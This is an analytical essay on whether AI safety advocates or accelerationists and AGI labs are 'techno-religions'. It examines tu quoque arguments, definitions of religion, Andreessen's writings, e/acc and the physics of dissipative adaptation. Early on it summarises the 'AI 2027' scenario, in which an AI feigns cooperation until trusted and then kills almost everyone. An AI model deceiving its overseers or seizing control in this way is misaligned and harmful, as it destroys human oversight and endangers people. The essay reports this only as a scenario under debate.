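# Counter-accusations that accelerationism and AGI labs are the real techno-religions

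## The cult charge, the counter-charge and the meaning of "religion"

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often accuse one another of practising a religion. AI safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that society should slow it, regulate it or make it safe first. Their opponents make the cult charge, calling them a cult or an apocalyptic sect waiting for a machine to end the world. Some advocates and onlookers respond with the counter-charge that the real religion belongs to the enthusiasts who want AI as fast as possible and the company founders who talk of building something like a god.

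The counter-charge is a tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), which answers a criticism by saying that the critic has the same fault. Textbooks list this as a fallacy, which is roughly right, though it also has honest uses. The word "religion" causes more trouble, because scholars of religion have never agreed on what it means.

### Who is arguing with whom

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a capable person can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, or than all humans together. "AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, illustrates what safety advocates fear from superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes one of its endings in his sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In that ending, an AI cooperates until people believe it is safe, brings cures and prosperity,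 and then in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans are in its way. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has shaped much of the AI safety movement, argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die.

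Many advocates came from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. Rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better about large questions. Effective altruists take a similarly calculating approach to charity and ethics, and some later argued that shaping the far future is a moral priority, a view called longtermism. Accelerationists want the opposite policy. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), they largely think that the risk of extinction is low and that unregulated development will bring a utopia. Their most visible movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its name is a jab at effective altruism. Its founders talk of following the "will of the universe".

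The companies trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), do not belong clearly to either camp. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people there interested in AGI. Former OpenAI researchers, many of them with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI did too little about safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, both among the safety movement's most influential donors. A safety advocate who calls the laboratories a cult may well be talking about friends. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, described to Religion News Service parties at which half the guests believe the other half is "driving humanity extinct".

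Other critics distrust both camps. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the two draw on a single bundle of ideologies, which they call TESCREAL. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the extinction story as something the AI industry has imposed on the public.

### The charge and the reply

The strongest version of the cult charge is that the safety movement has a prophet in Yudkowsky, a body of writings for converts to read, an inner circle, an apocalypse, and a promise of something close to immortality if AI turns out well. On this account, its members befriend, employ and fund one another. They reached their forecast through this community and would keep it whatever happened in the labs, so the public has no more reason to heed them than to heed a street preacher.

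Few critics make the whole case at once. Ian Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) tells the rationalists' history under headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles", and alleges abusive experiments inside the community. Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse*, published by Just Tech, sets the "doomer scenario" beside a list of dates on which people once expected the world to end. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects an AI catastrophe. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge in April 2026 with just the phrase "apocalypse cult".

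The charge became more common that September, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that drew an enormous audience. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, one of which was calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked after the resignation. Johnston sympathizes with the safety side and searched for accounts pushing the message, so his count is decent evidence of how a set of busy critics behaved but weak evidence about anyone else.

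In a related accusation about money, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist funders, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. Taking a billionaire's grant doesn't show whether someone is devout or right, so a claim like Sacks's needs its own evidence and does little to support the claim about religion.

The counter-charge also has a strong version, which Nathalie Maréchal (2026) makes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. She describes an industry whose believers expect to create an all-knowing machine that will solve humanity's problems, treat speed as a moral duty, and look forward to merging their minds with the machine. She calls this the cult of AI and warns that its members now hold power. Maréchal was not defending herself against an accusation, and her case does not depend on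 the cult charge. It becomes a tu quoque only when someone uses it to answer that charge. Her list of suspect ideologies also includes rationalism and effective altruism, which matters for safety advocates who want to borrow her argument.

### What "you too" can and cannot do

The stock example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, is a neighbour who recommends regular exercise but never takes any. Rejecting the advice for that reason is a mistake, because exercise is just as good for the listener either way. Likewise, even if every accelerationist devoutly worshipped machines, safety advocates might still be a cult, and AI might still be deadly or harmless.

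People who say that the other side is the *real* religion go further than "you too", because they also claim that their own side is not a religion. Facts about accelerationists cannot support that claim, which needs an argument about the safety movement.

A person can use a tu quoque to ask a critic to apply one rule to everybody. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, summarizes the traditional view that a tu quoque is a legitimate request for coherence but not a good argument. Scott Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, gives the example of a father who sends his child to bed at 7:30 on the ground that everyone needs a good night's sleep. The child objects that the father stays up much later. The child has every right to raise this, and the objection gives the father a chance to explain that adults need less sleep.

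Someone who calls Yudkowsky a cultist for expecting a godlike machine can be asked why the same expectation does not make cultists of the people building one. The force of this question depends on whether the two cases are alike, a condition Aikin attaches to every argument of this kind. Brennan thinks they often are not. On Brennan's reading, Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect something that could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. If Brennan is right, the question has little force against Andreessen on this point, but it has considerable force against anyone who mocks Yudkowsky and applauds Elon Musk, who, as Maréchal recounts, predicted in 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity within five years.

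A tu quoque can also challenge the critic's standing, meaning the right to blame. In *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, Isserow imagines Jack, who has been rude to baristas in the past and now blames Gerald for being rude to their barista. Jack is poorly placed to complain, but Gerald was still rude, and a more polite customer could make the same complaint.

Standing to blame differs a little from authority as a source of information. Aikin gives the example of a father who smokes telling his son that smoking is unhealthy. The son may wonder whether his father means it, and that doubt is a fair reason not to accept the claim on his father's word alone, but not a reason to ignore the medical evidence. Aikin does allow that a speaker's insincerity can justify reading his arguments more suspiciously, since he may have picked evidence that suits his case.

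He adds two conditions that matter in a field where people have changed sides. The inconsistency should be a habit rather than a lapse, and it should be recent, since an atheist is not a hypocrite for having once served as an altar boy. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, was good and that people should help bring it about. Under the second condition, that statement is too old to make his present warnings hypocritical.

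Aikin also warns that a debater who is losing on substance can move the discussion to the opponent's character, and may even win there by making the opponent too uncomfortable to go on. Where this becomes normal, he writes, speakers impose "a social price for having views" on each other.

### What it means to call a movement a religion

On a substantive definition, a movement is a religion if its members believe in a certain kind of reality. In 1871, the anthropologist Edward Tylor required only "belief in spiritual beings". William James later widened the requirement to belief in "an unseen order" with which people should bring themselves into harmony. His definition includes Daoism, although the Dao has no mind and hears no prayers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* covers both definitions and several attempts to revise them.

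Very little in the AI dispute meets Tylor's definition. The nearest case is Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the American tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Greg Epstein says in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski closed it in 2021, gave its remaining money to a civil rights fund, and announced a revival in 2023. Even this church may fail a strict substantive definition. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack proposes to look for "superempirical" things, which are neither empirical themselves nor the product of anything empirical, and a computer program written by engineers is both. The counter-charge fits James's wording better, because people who want to align themselves with the "will of the universe" come closer to it than people who forecast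 that a machine will kill them.

Functional definitions identify religion by what a way of life does for people rather than by beliefs about what exists. Émile Durkheim counted as religion whatever practices unite a group into one moral community. Paul Tillich defined it as whatever concern organises a person's values. A movement that gives its members meaning, company, ritual and a hope of rescue can qualify without a god. Such definitions have the drawback of being broad, and scholars have used them to find religion in capitalism, nationalism, Marxism and celebrity fandom.

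An older dispute shows how easily the label "religion" can be applied. The programmer Eric Raymond had claimed that environmentalism is a religion, with wasting energy as its sin, genetically modified food as its taboo, global warming as its apocalypse and weekly recycling as its ritual. In Slate Star Codex's *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015), Scott Alexander replied by doing the same to investing, medicine and not stepping in front of buses. If Raymond's method is sound, avoiding buses is a religion too, since it has a commandment, a ritual (looking both ways), priests (crossing guards), holy places (crosswalks) and terrible vengeance on the wicked.

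Alexander then conceded that the joke goes too far. Environmentalism does seem more religious to him than gun control, because people build a world-view, a circle of friends and a taste in art around environmentalism but hardly ever around gun control. He preferred to call such things communities, because he thought "religion" unfairly suggests blind faith. Alexander has an interest here, since he is a rationalist and his own circle gets called a religion. But if his argument protects LessWrong from the label, it equally protects accelerationists, who have their own slogans and in-jokes.

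Family resemblance is a compromise between the two approaches. On this view, which scholars usually trace to Ludwig Wittgenstein, religions share a pool of features, none of which is essential. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five: belief in superempirical beings or powers, ethical norms, worship rituals, benefits that participants expect from taking part, and a sense of being a distinct community. A group with three of these is a borderline religion, and a group with two is at most a "quasi-religion". Rationalists plainly have ethical norms and a sense of themselves as a community, and arguably expect benefits. Worship and belief in superempirical powers are much harder to find among them. That gives them two or three of the five features, and accelerationists would probably score about the same, as would many political parties. Some scholars narrow the category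 by requiring the superempirical feature, which excludes nearly everyone in the AI dispute.

### Two complaints under one word

Most people who call a movement a religion have no definition in mind. A participant in *Is Rationalism a Religion?*, a LessWrong discussion, suggested that they use the word to hint that the followers are dogmatic without saying so, and that "cult" is the stronger form. Used this way, the word is a complaint that the followers lack good evidence for their beliefs. Others use it to complain about values, meaning that the followers revere a machine or a process above human beings. A reader commenting under Alexander's essay linked the two complaints to different speakers, saying that a religious person who calls something a religion objects that it has taken God's place, while an unbeliever objects that it is irrational.

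Christian teachers used to divide religious life into creed (what people believe), cult (what they worship) and code (what rules they follow). The complaint about evidence is an attack on a creed, and the complaint about values concerns worship and the conduct that follows from it. Maréchal makes both complaints when she calls the industry's ideas "blatantly divorced from empirical reality and basic morality".

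They can come apart, however. Suppose a company succeeds in building a superintelligence. Nobody could then say that its founders had believed in such a machine without grounds, but the complaint about their values would become more pressing, because people who did not mind seeing humans replaced would have the means to do it. Safety advocates are in nearly the reverse position. If AI turns out to be harmless, their critics were right about the evidence, and it would still be odd to accuse them of caring too little for human beings, whose survival is what they campaign for. (Duncan's allegations of abuse fit neither complaint. They concern how a group treats its members, and a group can treat its members badly while being right about machines.)

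This means the two sides can talk past each other. A critic tells safety advocates that they have no evidence for their apocalypse, and an advocate answers that accelerationists worship technology. That answer may be true and may matter more than the original charge, but it alleges a different fault, so it is not a "you too" reply. To return the same charge, the advocate has to argue that accelerationists also believe without grounds, for instance that their confidence in a glorious outcome rests on no better forecast than safety advocates' confidence in a terrible one.

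### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Critics often support the complaint about evidence with a story about the belief's origins. They say safety advocates fear an apocalypse because they grew up in a culture full of apocalyptic ideas, or because they lost a faith and needed another. Anyone who concludes from such a story alone that the belief is false commits the genetic fallacy. The handbook chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) says that a claim's history may be informative but need not determine whether the claim is true.

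Philosophers disagree about how far a belief's origins bear on whether it is true. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes cases in which the cause of a belief is logically relevant to it, including some where the best explanation of why people believe something is that it is true. The LessWrong post *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of people who trust a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue because they know how the program searches, even though they cannot check the search themselves. Origins can also count against a belief. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses the theory that humans believe in gods because their minds are too quick to detect invisible agents, and suggests that researchers are merely being polite when they call this theory neutral about whether gods exist.

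One reasonable test is whether the process that produced a belief would have produced it even if it were false. If so, the number of people who hold the belief is weak evidence for it, though it may still be true. Alexander admits that members of a close community tend to take contrary evidence as an attack on who they are. Agreement among a thousand believers who all read the same forum is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent witnesses. The same discount applies to the beliefs of founders whose fortunes depend on AGI arriving, but not to experiments or arguments that outsiders can check.

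Resemblance to religion is even weaker evidence. Epstein's other main example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment on LessWrong in which a future AI tortures everyone who failed to help create it. He calls it "AI hell". The likeness is obvious, but it shows at most that someone reinvented damnation, and Yudkowsky eventually banned the topic from the site. Thelot's comparison with failed prophecies is stronger, since a long run of false alarms is a reason to start out doubtful about the next one. But the record is flawed as evidence because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction to it. Initial doubt also has to give way to evidence about the specific case. Raymond cast global warming as the apocalypse of the environmentalist faith, and although the comparison fitted rather well, measured temperatures kept rising.

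## Marc Andreessen's cult charge and his own manifesto

Marc Andreessen co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers, co-founded Netscape, and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In June 2023 he published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that called AI risk a cult. That October he published a manifesto in which many sentences begin "We believe" and which ends with a list of patron saints. Aikin says an inconsistency must be recent to count as hypocrisy, and a gap of four months meets that condition. Andreessen is therefore the easiest case for testing whether someone who calls others a cult can pass his own test.

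### The June essay

Andreessen published the essay on the website of his firm, a16z. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington. It opens with the "good news" that AI will not destroy the world and may save it. Andreessen compares the alarm to earlier panics over electric lighting, cars and radio, but grants that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern.

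Andreessen sorts the people who want regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", labels that economists take from American Prohibition. Baptists sincerely thought that alcohol ruined society, while bootleggers made money selling it illegally. In AI, the Baptists truly believe in the danger, and the Bootleggers hope that regulation will shield them from competitors. Andreessen thinks the Bootleggers usually win. He cites the banking law Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", after which the same banks grew much larger. He adds that anyone who receives a salary or a grant for spreading AI panic is probably a Bootlegger too.

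Andreessen then says that attacking motives is not enough, and he gives two arguments against the fear of extinction. First, he calls the fear a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that because it has not evolved to fight for survival, it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Second, he calls the safety case "non-scientific". He asks what its testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He says safety advocates mostly reply that nobody can prove disaster won't happen.

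Andreessen then returns to motives, which he says he would normally leave alone. He suggests that some AI builders confess guilt to claim importance, and that some experts are paid to worry. His third explanation is that AI risk "has developed into a cult", whose wealthy donors until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As evidence, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserts AI terms in square brackets. He concludes that such a group's beliefs should not shape the law.

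### What is creed and what is style in the manifesto

Most of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is about economics. Andreessen argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that free markets develop it best, and that cheap energy and cheap intelligence could together make almost everything abundant. Many of the sentences that begin "We believe" would look ordinary in a textbook. One endorses David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, the idea that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading.

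The patron saints are largely a joke. Andreessen offers them in place of "detailed endnotes and citations" and promises that whoever reads them will become a Techno-Optimist. The 56 names include Andy Warhol, John Galt (a character in an Ayn Rand novel) and Bertrand Russell, who wrote *Why I Am Not a Christian*. Based Beff Jezos, the online persona of a founder of effective accelerationism, comes first because the list is alphabetical and names that start with an "@" come before the letter A.

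Other features are harder to explain as style. Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology created it. He is therefore confident even about problems nobody has met yet. He also calls advancing technology one of the most virtuous things people can do, and in June he had already called the spread of AI "a moral obligation".

His most extreme claim is that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, are "a form of murder". The reasoning is partly sound. If AI would find a cure next year, a two-year delay would let patients die whom the cure could have saved, and someone could try to estimate how many. But safety advocates think AI may itself kill people, possibly everyone, and calling a delay murder on balance assumes that they are wrong. Andreessen does not argue for that assumption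 in the manifesto. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign", alongside "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

He says that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, which is hard to reconcile with his talk of murder. He thinks people hold these ideas because they suffer from "ressentiment", a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage, and that Techno-Optimists must help them out of a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". This is the closest the manifesto comes to dogmatism because, like the word "cult" in June, it gives a reason why people disagree without showing where they went wrong.

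Other passages point the opposite way. Andreessen denies being a utopian, says he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", and praises testing ideas empirically. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's preference for questions without answers over answers that nobody may question. He also doesn't put machines above people. He says the "techno-capital machine", his term (borrowed from the philosopher Nick Land) for markets and technology working together, "works for us", and he calls people "the ultimate resource". Effective accelerationists invoke a thermodynamic "will of the universe", but Andreessen's manifesto gives little support to the complaint about values and more to the complaint about evidence.

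### Holding October to June's standard

The table compares each element of Andreessen's bracketed definition with his June description of safety advocates and the closest match in his manifesto.

| Element of millenarianism | Safety advocates, according to Andreessen in June | Nearest match in the October manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| A coming transformation of society | The arrival of AI | An "intelligence takeoff" |
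| Everything changes afterwards | Utopia, dystopia or the end of the world | Prices near zero, 50 billion people or more, settlements on other planets |
| Only dramatic events can bring the change | AI bans, airstrikes on data centres, nuclear strikes | None: change happens "on the margin" |
| A devout group brings it about or survives it | The believers in AI risk | People who deliberately remake themselves to advance technology |
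| After a disaster or battle, a purified world rewards believers | A world with AI bans, in which others admit they were right | Abundance for everyone, with no disaster first |

The manifesto matches two elements well and a third loosely. It lacks the catastrophe and final battle that make a millenarian movement frightening, so the counter-charge is weaker on this count than it first looks.

Andreessen's application of the definition to AI safety advocates is not much better, though. The definition says dramatic events bring about the transformation that believers long for, but the events he names are bans and airstrikes meant to stop that transformation. His purified world is only a regulated one, and the reward is being able to say "I told you so". The safety advocates who come closest to his definition are those who expect near-immortality if AI turns out well, and a ban would postpone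 that.

His own side's claims do worse on his test of falsifiability. In June he argued that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". He then imagined AI replacing all existing human labour, and said prices would collapse, spending power would soar and new industries would hire people and AI. If AI took those jobs as well, "the cycle would repeat". By this reasoning he is right however many workers AI replaces. Lasting mass unemployment would presumably count against him, but people would find that out only by living through it. He finds the same fault in forecasts of extinction. The claim that technology can solve every material problem is even harder to falsify, because a believer can always answer an unsolved problem by asking for more technology.

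Andreessen can defend his optimism with historical evidence. Living standards have risen enormously since the eighteenth century, and earlier predictions of permanent technological unemployment failed. This evidence is stronger than anything in a typical creed, but it supports his forecast for AI only to the extent that AI resembles looms and electricity. He and the safety advocates disagree about whether it does.

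### Who noticed the resemblance

Within about a week of Andreessen's June essay, well before the manifesto, the advertising blog Adpulp applied the word "religion" to Andreessen himself. It quoted his line about moral obligation and wrote that this was no longer PR or promotion: "It's religion." In October, Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) called the manifesto "more a religious catechism" than a manifesto.

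The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto and called it an "apostolic credo". A month later, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay for The Economist, he wrote that Andreessen had "fulminated" against an AI-risk cult in June, and that the backlash Andreessen represented was now becoming a religion too. He called the manifesto "a Nicene creed for the cult of progress", referring to the fourth-century Christian statement of faith that begins "We believe in one God".

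Farrell called both camps cults. He compared rationalists to medieval philosophers debating the nature of angels, and complained that the quarrel crowded out practical questions about who benefits from AI. Someone who quotes his line about the Nicene creed to defend the safety movement leaves out that he criticized the movement too.

Critics also disagree about what Andreessen is guilty of. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, writes that he "worshipped" the techno-capital machine, but her main point is that his philosophy is a thin cover for greed, which would make him less of a sincere believer. In the June essay's own terms, White takes him for a Bootlegger and Farrell mostly takes him for a Baptist. The essay's rule about salaries and grants would favour White's reading, since Andreessen ends the essay by saying how thrilled he and his firm are to back AI engineers.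 Farrell's phrase "a prosperity gospel for venture capitalists" covers both readings, because it describes a doctrine that assures rich people that their profits and everyone's progress always coincide.

The religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns is more careful with the label. In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), she hears a "creedal note" in the manifesto but also an echo of American yard signs declaring that the household believes "science is real". The comparison shows that secular politics also uses strings of "we believe" statements. For van Geuns, "secular religion" is "not a gotcha but a guidepost". The label points scholars to where people are making large promises about a coming age, and leaves open whether those promises are false.

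### Answering the label and answering the argument

Other critics responded to Andreessen's arguments without discussing religion. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed him earlier in 2023, disputed the June essay's claim that people will control AI because they build it. Patel replied that builders often lose control of what they build, citing the Chernobyl nuclear plant, whose engineers did not want a meltdown. Andreessen expects AI to be enormously capable, which makes a loss of control more serious. Patel's reply does not require AI to be alive or to hate anyone, just as a chess program can take its opponent's queen without wanting anything in the human sense.

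Some readers who sided with Andreessen objected that current AI systems are statistical models with no known path to general intelligence. They argued that regulating an imagined machine would be like regulating lasers because someone might build one that burns through the Earth. Others replied that many experts in the field considered the danger real. The two sides did not settle the matter, but they were arguing about how capable AI would become and whether people could control it, and one side can turn out to be wrong on those questions.

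*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a response on the blog of another venture firm, Point Nine, complained that Andreessen had resorted to "psychoanalyzing" people instead of addressing their concerns. It said his only comment on the issue itself was that AI has no goals because it is not alive. That is a little unfair, since he also asked for a testable hypothesis, which is a reasonable request. But the complaint identifies a problem for readers, which is that the essay spends more words on the supposed cult than on the argument its members make.

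In reply to the manifesto, the economist Joshua Gans argued that progress needs people who challenge a technology, and that a society made up entirely of techno-optimists would probably be one of "technological frustration". This is awkward for Andreessen, who praises markets for drawing on many people's scattered knowledge. Farrell talked of creeds, but he also drew on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to argue that new technology benefits most people only when workers and their allies have enough power to claim a share. If so, Andreessen is wrong that the gains flow to society on their own, whether or not his belief is religious.

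Farrell's point about workers doesn't depend on the religious language in his essay. The line about the Nicene creed is more memorable, but a reader who accepts it learns only that Andreessen sounds devout, not whether slowing AI would cause deaths.

### What Andreessen did afterwards

Neither kind of reply seems to have changed his mind. He blocked Patel on Twitter. In January 2026 his firm re-released two podcast episodes from 2023, one on each text. The summary of a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) still describes fears of existential catastrophe as "misplaced". He made the "apocalypse cult" remark three months after the re-release, when critics had been answering him with the word "religion" for nearly three years.

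Andreessen's forecast may have become more modest. *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a16z's summary of an April 2026 interview, says that "both AI utopians and doomers" are too optimistic about the pace of change, given the messy reality of eight billion people. This is closer to Brennan's description of him as expecting something like another internet than to the manifesto's takeoff to "unimagined heights". If this is his settled view, critics who call him a prophet of the coming age will have to rely mainly on what he wrote in 2023.

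## Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

Based Beff Jezos, the first of the patron saints listed in Andreessen's manifesto, is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. In May 2022 Verdon and three co-authors published the newsletter that began e/acc. Andreessen values technology because it works for people, whereas Verdon argued that physics favours the spread of intelligence and that people should help it spread, even if that intelligence is not human. Verdon's argument gives more support to the charge that accelerationism is a religion than Andreessen's manifesto does.

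### From heat to faith

Verdon set out his reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that he described as "quickly put together". The central argument has five steps:

1. Life emerged through dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's account of how matter driven by an energy source can settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy. Verdon takes this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
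2. Copying spreads matter of this kind, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, because it lets living things spot patterns that help them get resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" competing inside a larger one, civilization. Capitalism sends resources to whichever of them are useful to the whole, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence too.
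5. People should therefore accelerate the process and not try to slow it.

Verdon then writes that e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and hastening its limit, the "technocapital singularity". The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe", a phrase he puts in quotation marks himself and explains as a "thermodynamic bias" toward larger and smarter civilizations. He therefore need not think that the universe has a mind. But a bias is only a statistical fact, like the tendency of smoke to spread through a room. Verdon turns it into teleology, the view that nature moves toward a goal, when he asks people to adopt the bias as their own aim.

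Much of the rest is a case against central planning. Verdon argues that regulators rely on simple models of a complicated society, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that a free market adapts better because it tries more things. He supports this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Fisher was writing about inherited differences in reproduction, so applying the theorem to regulation is only an analogy. Still, a reader could accept Verdon's politics without accepting his claims about thermodynamics.

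The passages about human beings are harder to separate from the doctrine. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon expects intelligence to need non-biological bodies to reach the stars. He compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He also tells readers not to worry about "zombie" superintelligence, which would not be conscious, because he thinks it would be at an evolutionary disadvantage.

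### How much of it was a joke

On 1 December 2023, Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* identified Beff Jezos as Verdon. According to a comparison of voice recordings, the speaker was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. The article also collected his definitions of e/acc from Twitter. He had called it a virus that spreads optimism and a "biohack" for the mind. At other times he called it a "meta-religion", a kind of spirituality, or "not a cult".

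Nobody could mean all five literally, and Verdon was probably teasing people who would like to call him a cultist when he called his movement both a "meta-religion" and "not a cult". He was also open about wanting attention, telling Forbes that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has "got to engineer it to be viral". On this evidence, he used "meta-religion" as advertising, and critics who quote it as a confession are being unfair.

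But Verdon did mean some of it. He had once started a business selling digital collectibles as an April Fools' joke and kept it going when it made real money. He said the business was "meta-ironic" before it "became post-ironic", which could also describe e/acc. In the same interview he said, with no visible irony, that the movement's goal was to increase civilization's scale, measured by how much energy it produces and consumes. The movement attracted wealthy people, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among its supporters, some of whom added "e/acc" to their online names. For many others the label involved little commitment, and Studio Dirt quotes a Twitter user who called such tags "pronouns for tech people".

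The passage about faith in the *Notes* comes at the end of an argument from physics that Verdon offers seriously. If the argument works, "faith" is just a colourful word for confidence in a scientific result.

### Running the film backwards

Dissipative adaptation starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming some process that gives off heat to surroundings at a steady temperature, and then ask how likely the same events are to happen in reverse. Crooks found that

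$$\frac{P(\text{reverse})}{P(\text{forward})} = e^{-Q/kT}$$

Here Q is the heat the forward process releases, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. "Reverse" means the system starts from its final arrangement with every velocity flipped, and any outside forces act in the opposite order. If the process releases no heat, the ratio is one, and the forward and reverse processes are equally likely.

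*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong essay that checks Verdon's claims against England's work, uses billiards to illustrate the relation. Without friction, reversing every ball's velocity would make the balls retrace their paths. But friction on a real table turns their motion into heat, so the shot could run backward only if the atoms of the cloth happened to return that heat by pushing the balls in the right directions.

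A 0.17 kg billiard ball moving at 2 metres per second has ½ × 0.17 × 2² = 0.34 joules of kinetic energy, ignoring its spin, which it releases as heat as it comes to rest. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so Q/kT is roughly 8 × 10¹⁹. The chance that the ball will spontaneously start moving again and retrace its path is therefore about e^(−8×10¹⁹), a decimal point followed by about 35 billion billion zeros before the first nonzero digit.

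This explains why some changes are practically permanent. It does not show that changes which release a lot of heat are likely to occur, because the formula compares a process only with its own reversal. A barrel of gunpowder would release a lot of heat if lit, but it can sit untouched for a century.

### England's four terms

To get from permanence to likelihood, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compared two possible futures. A collection of particles starts in some state, an outside force keeps pushing on it, and after a fixed time it may have reached outcome A or outcome B. They obtained an equation that, in simplified notation, is

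$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \ln\frac{R_A}{R_B} + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

Each Δ stands for the value for A minus the value for B. If the right-hand side is positive, A is the likelier outcome.

- Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements would count as that outcome. Other things equal, an outcome that can come about in more ways is likelier, which favours disorder. (In the version that Perunov, Marsland and England (2016) published in Physical Review X, the corresponding term concerns how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium.)
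- R is the chance of the system going back to where it started. Surprisingly, an outcome is likelier if it is easier to reverse. The reason is that a low barrier between two states makes travel easier in both directions.
- Ψ is the average heat the system releases on its way to the outcome, divided by kT. More heat makes the outcome likelier, and this is the part that Verdon's argument relies on.
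- Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from one route to another. If the system releases a lot of heat on some routes and little on others, the outcome loses some or all of the advantage that Ψ gave it.

Perunov and colleagues illustrate the heat term with a particle that sits between two identical states, each behind a barrier. They make the left-hand state and its barrier rise and fall together, so the barrier to returning from the left stays the same height. If the barriers are ten times kT high, their formulas make the particle about 148 times as likely to hop left as right when the left barrier is lowest, and about 27 times as likely on average. At that lowest point, a hop to the left releases heat and a hop to the right releases none. In this example, drift in one direction is accompanied by the release of heat, as the equation requires.

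A second result of theirs is a problem for Verdon's measure of progress. When a system uses energy only to return to its starting state, the heat adds equally to Ψ and Φ, and the two contributions cancel. The equation therefore does not generally favor whatever burns the most energy.

The physicists were more cautious than their admirers. They saw "two significant reasons to doubt that" an earlier form of the equation "could be at all useful". First, calculating the chances of reversal requires knowing the rate of every possible change in the system, and a researcher who knew those rates might as well simulate the whole system. Second, extremely rare routes dominate the averages. They reduced the problem by counting only the likely routes, but predicting an outcome still requires knowing the chances of reversal. They also admitted that it "remains quite a mystery" how driven matter becomes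 better at absorbing energy without reproduction or natural selection, and they offered their answer as a plausibility argument.

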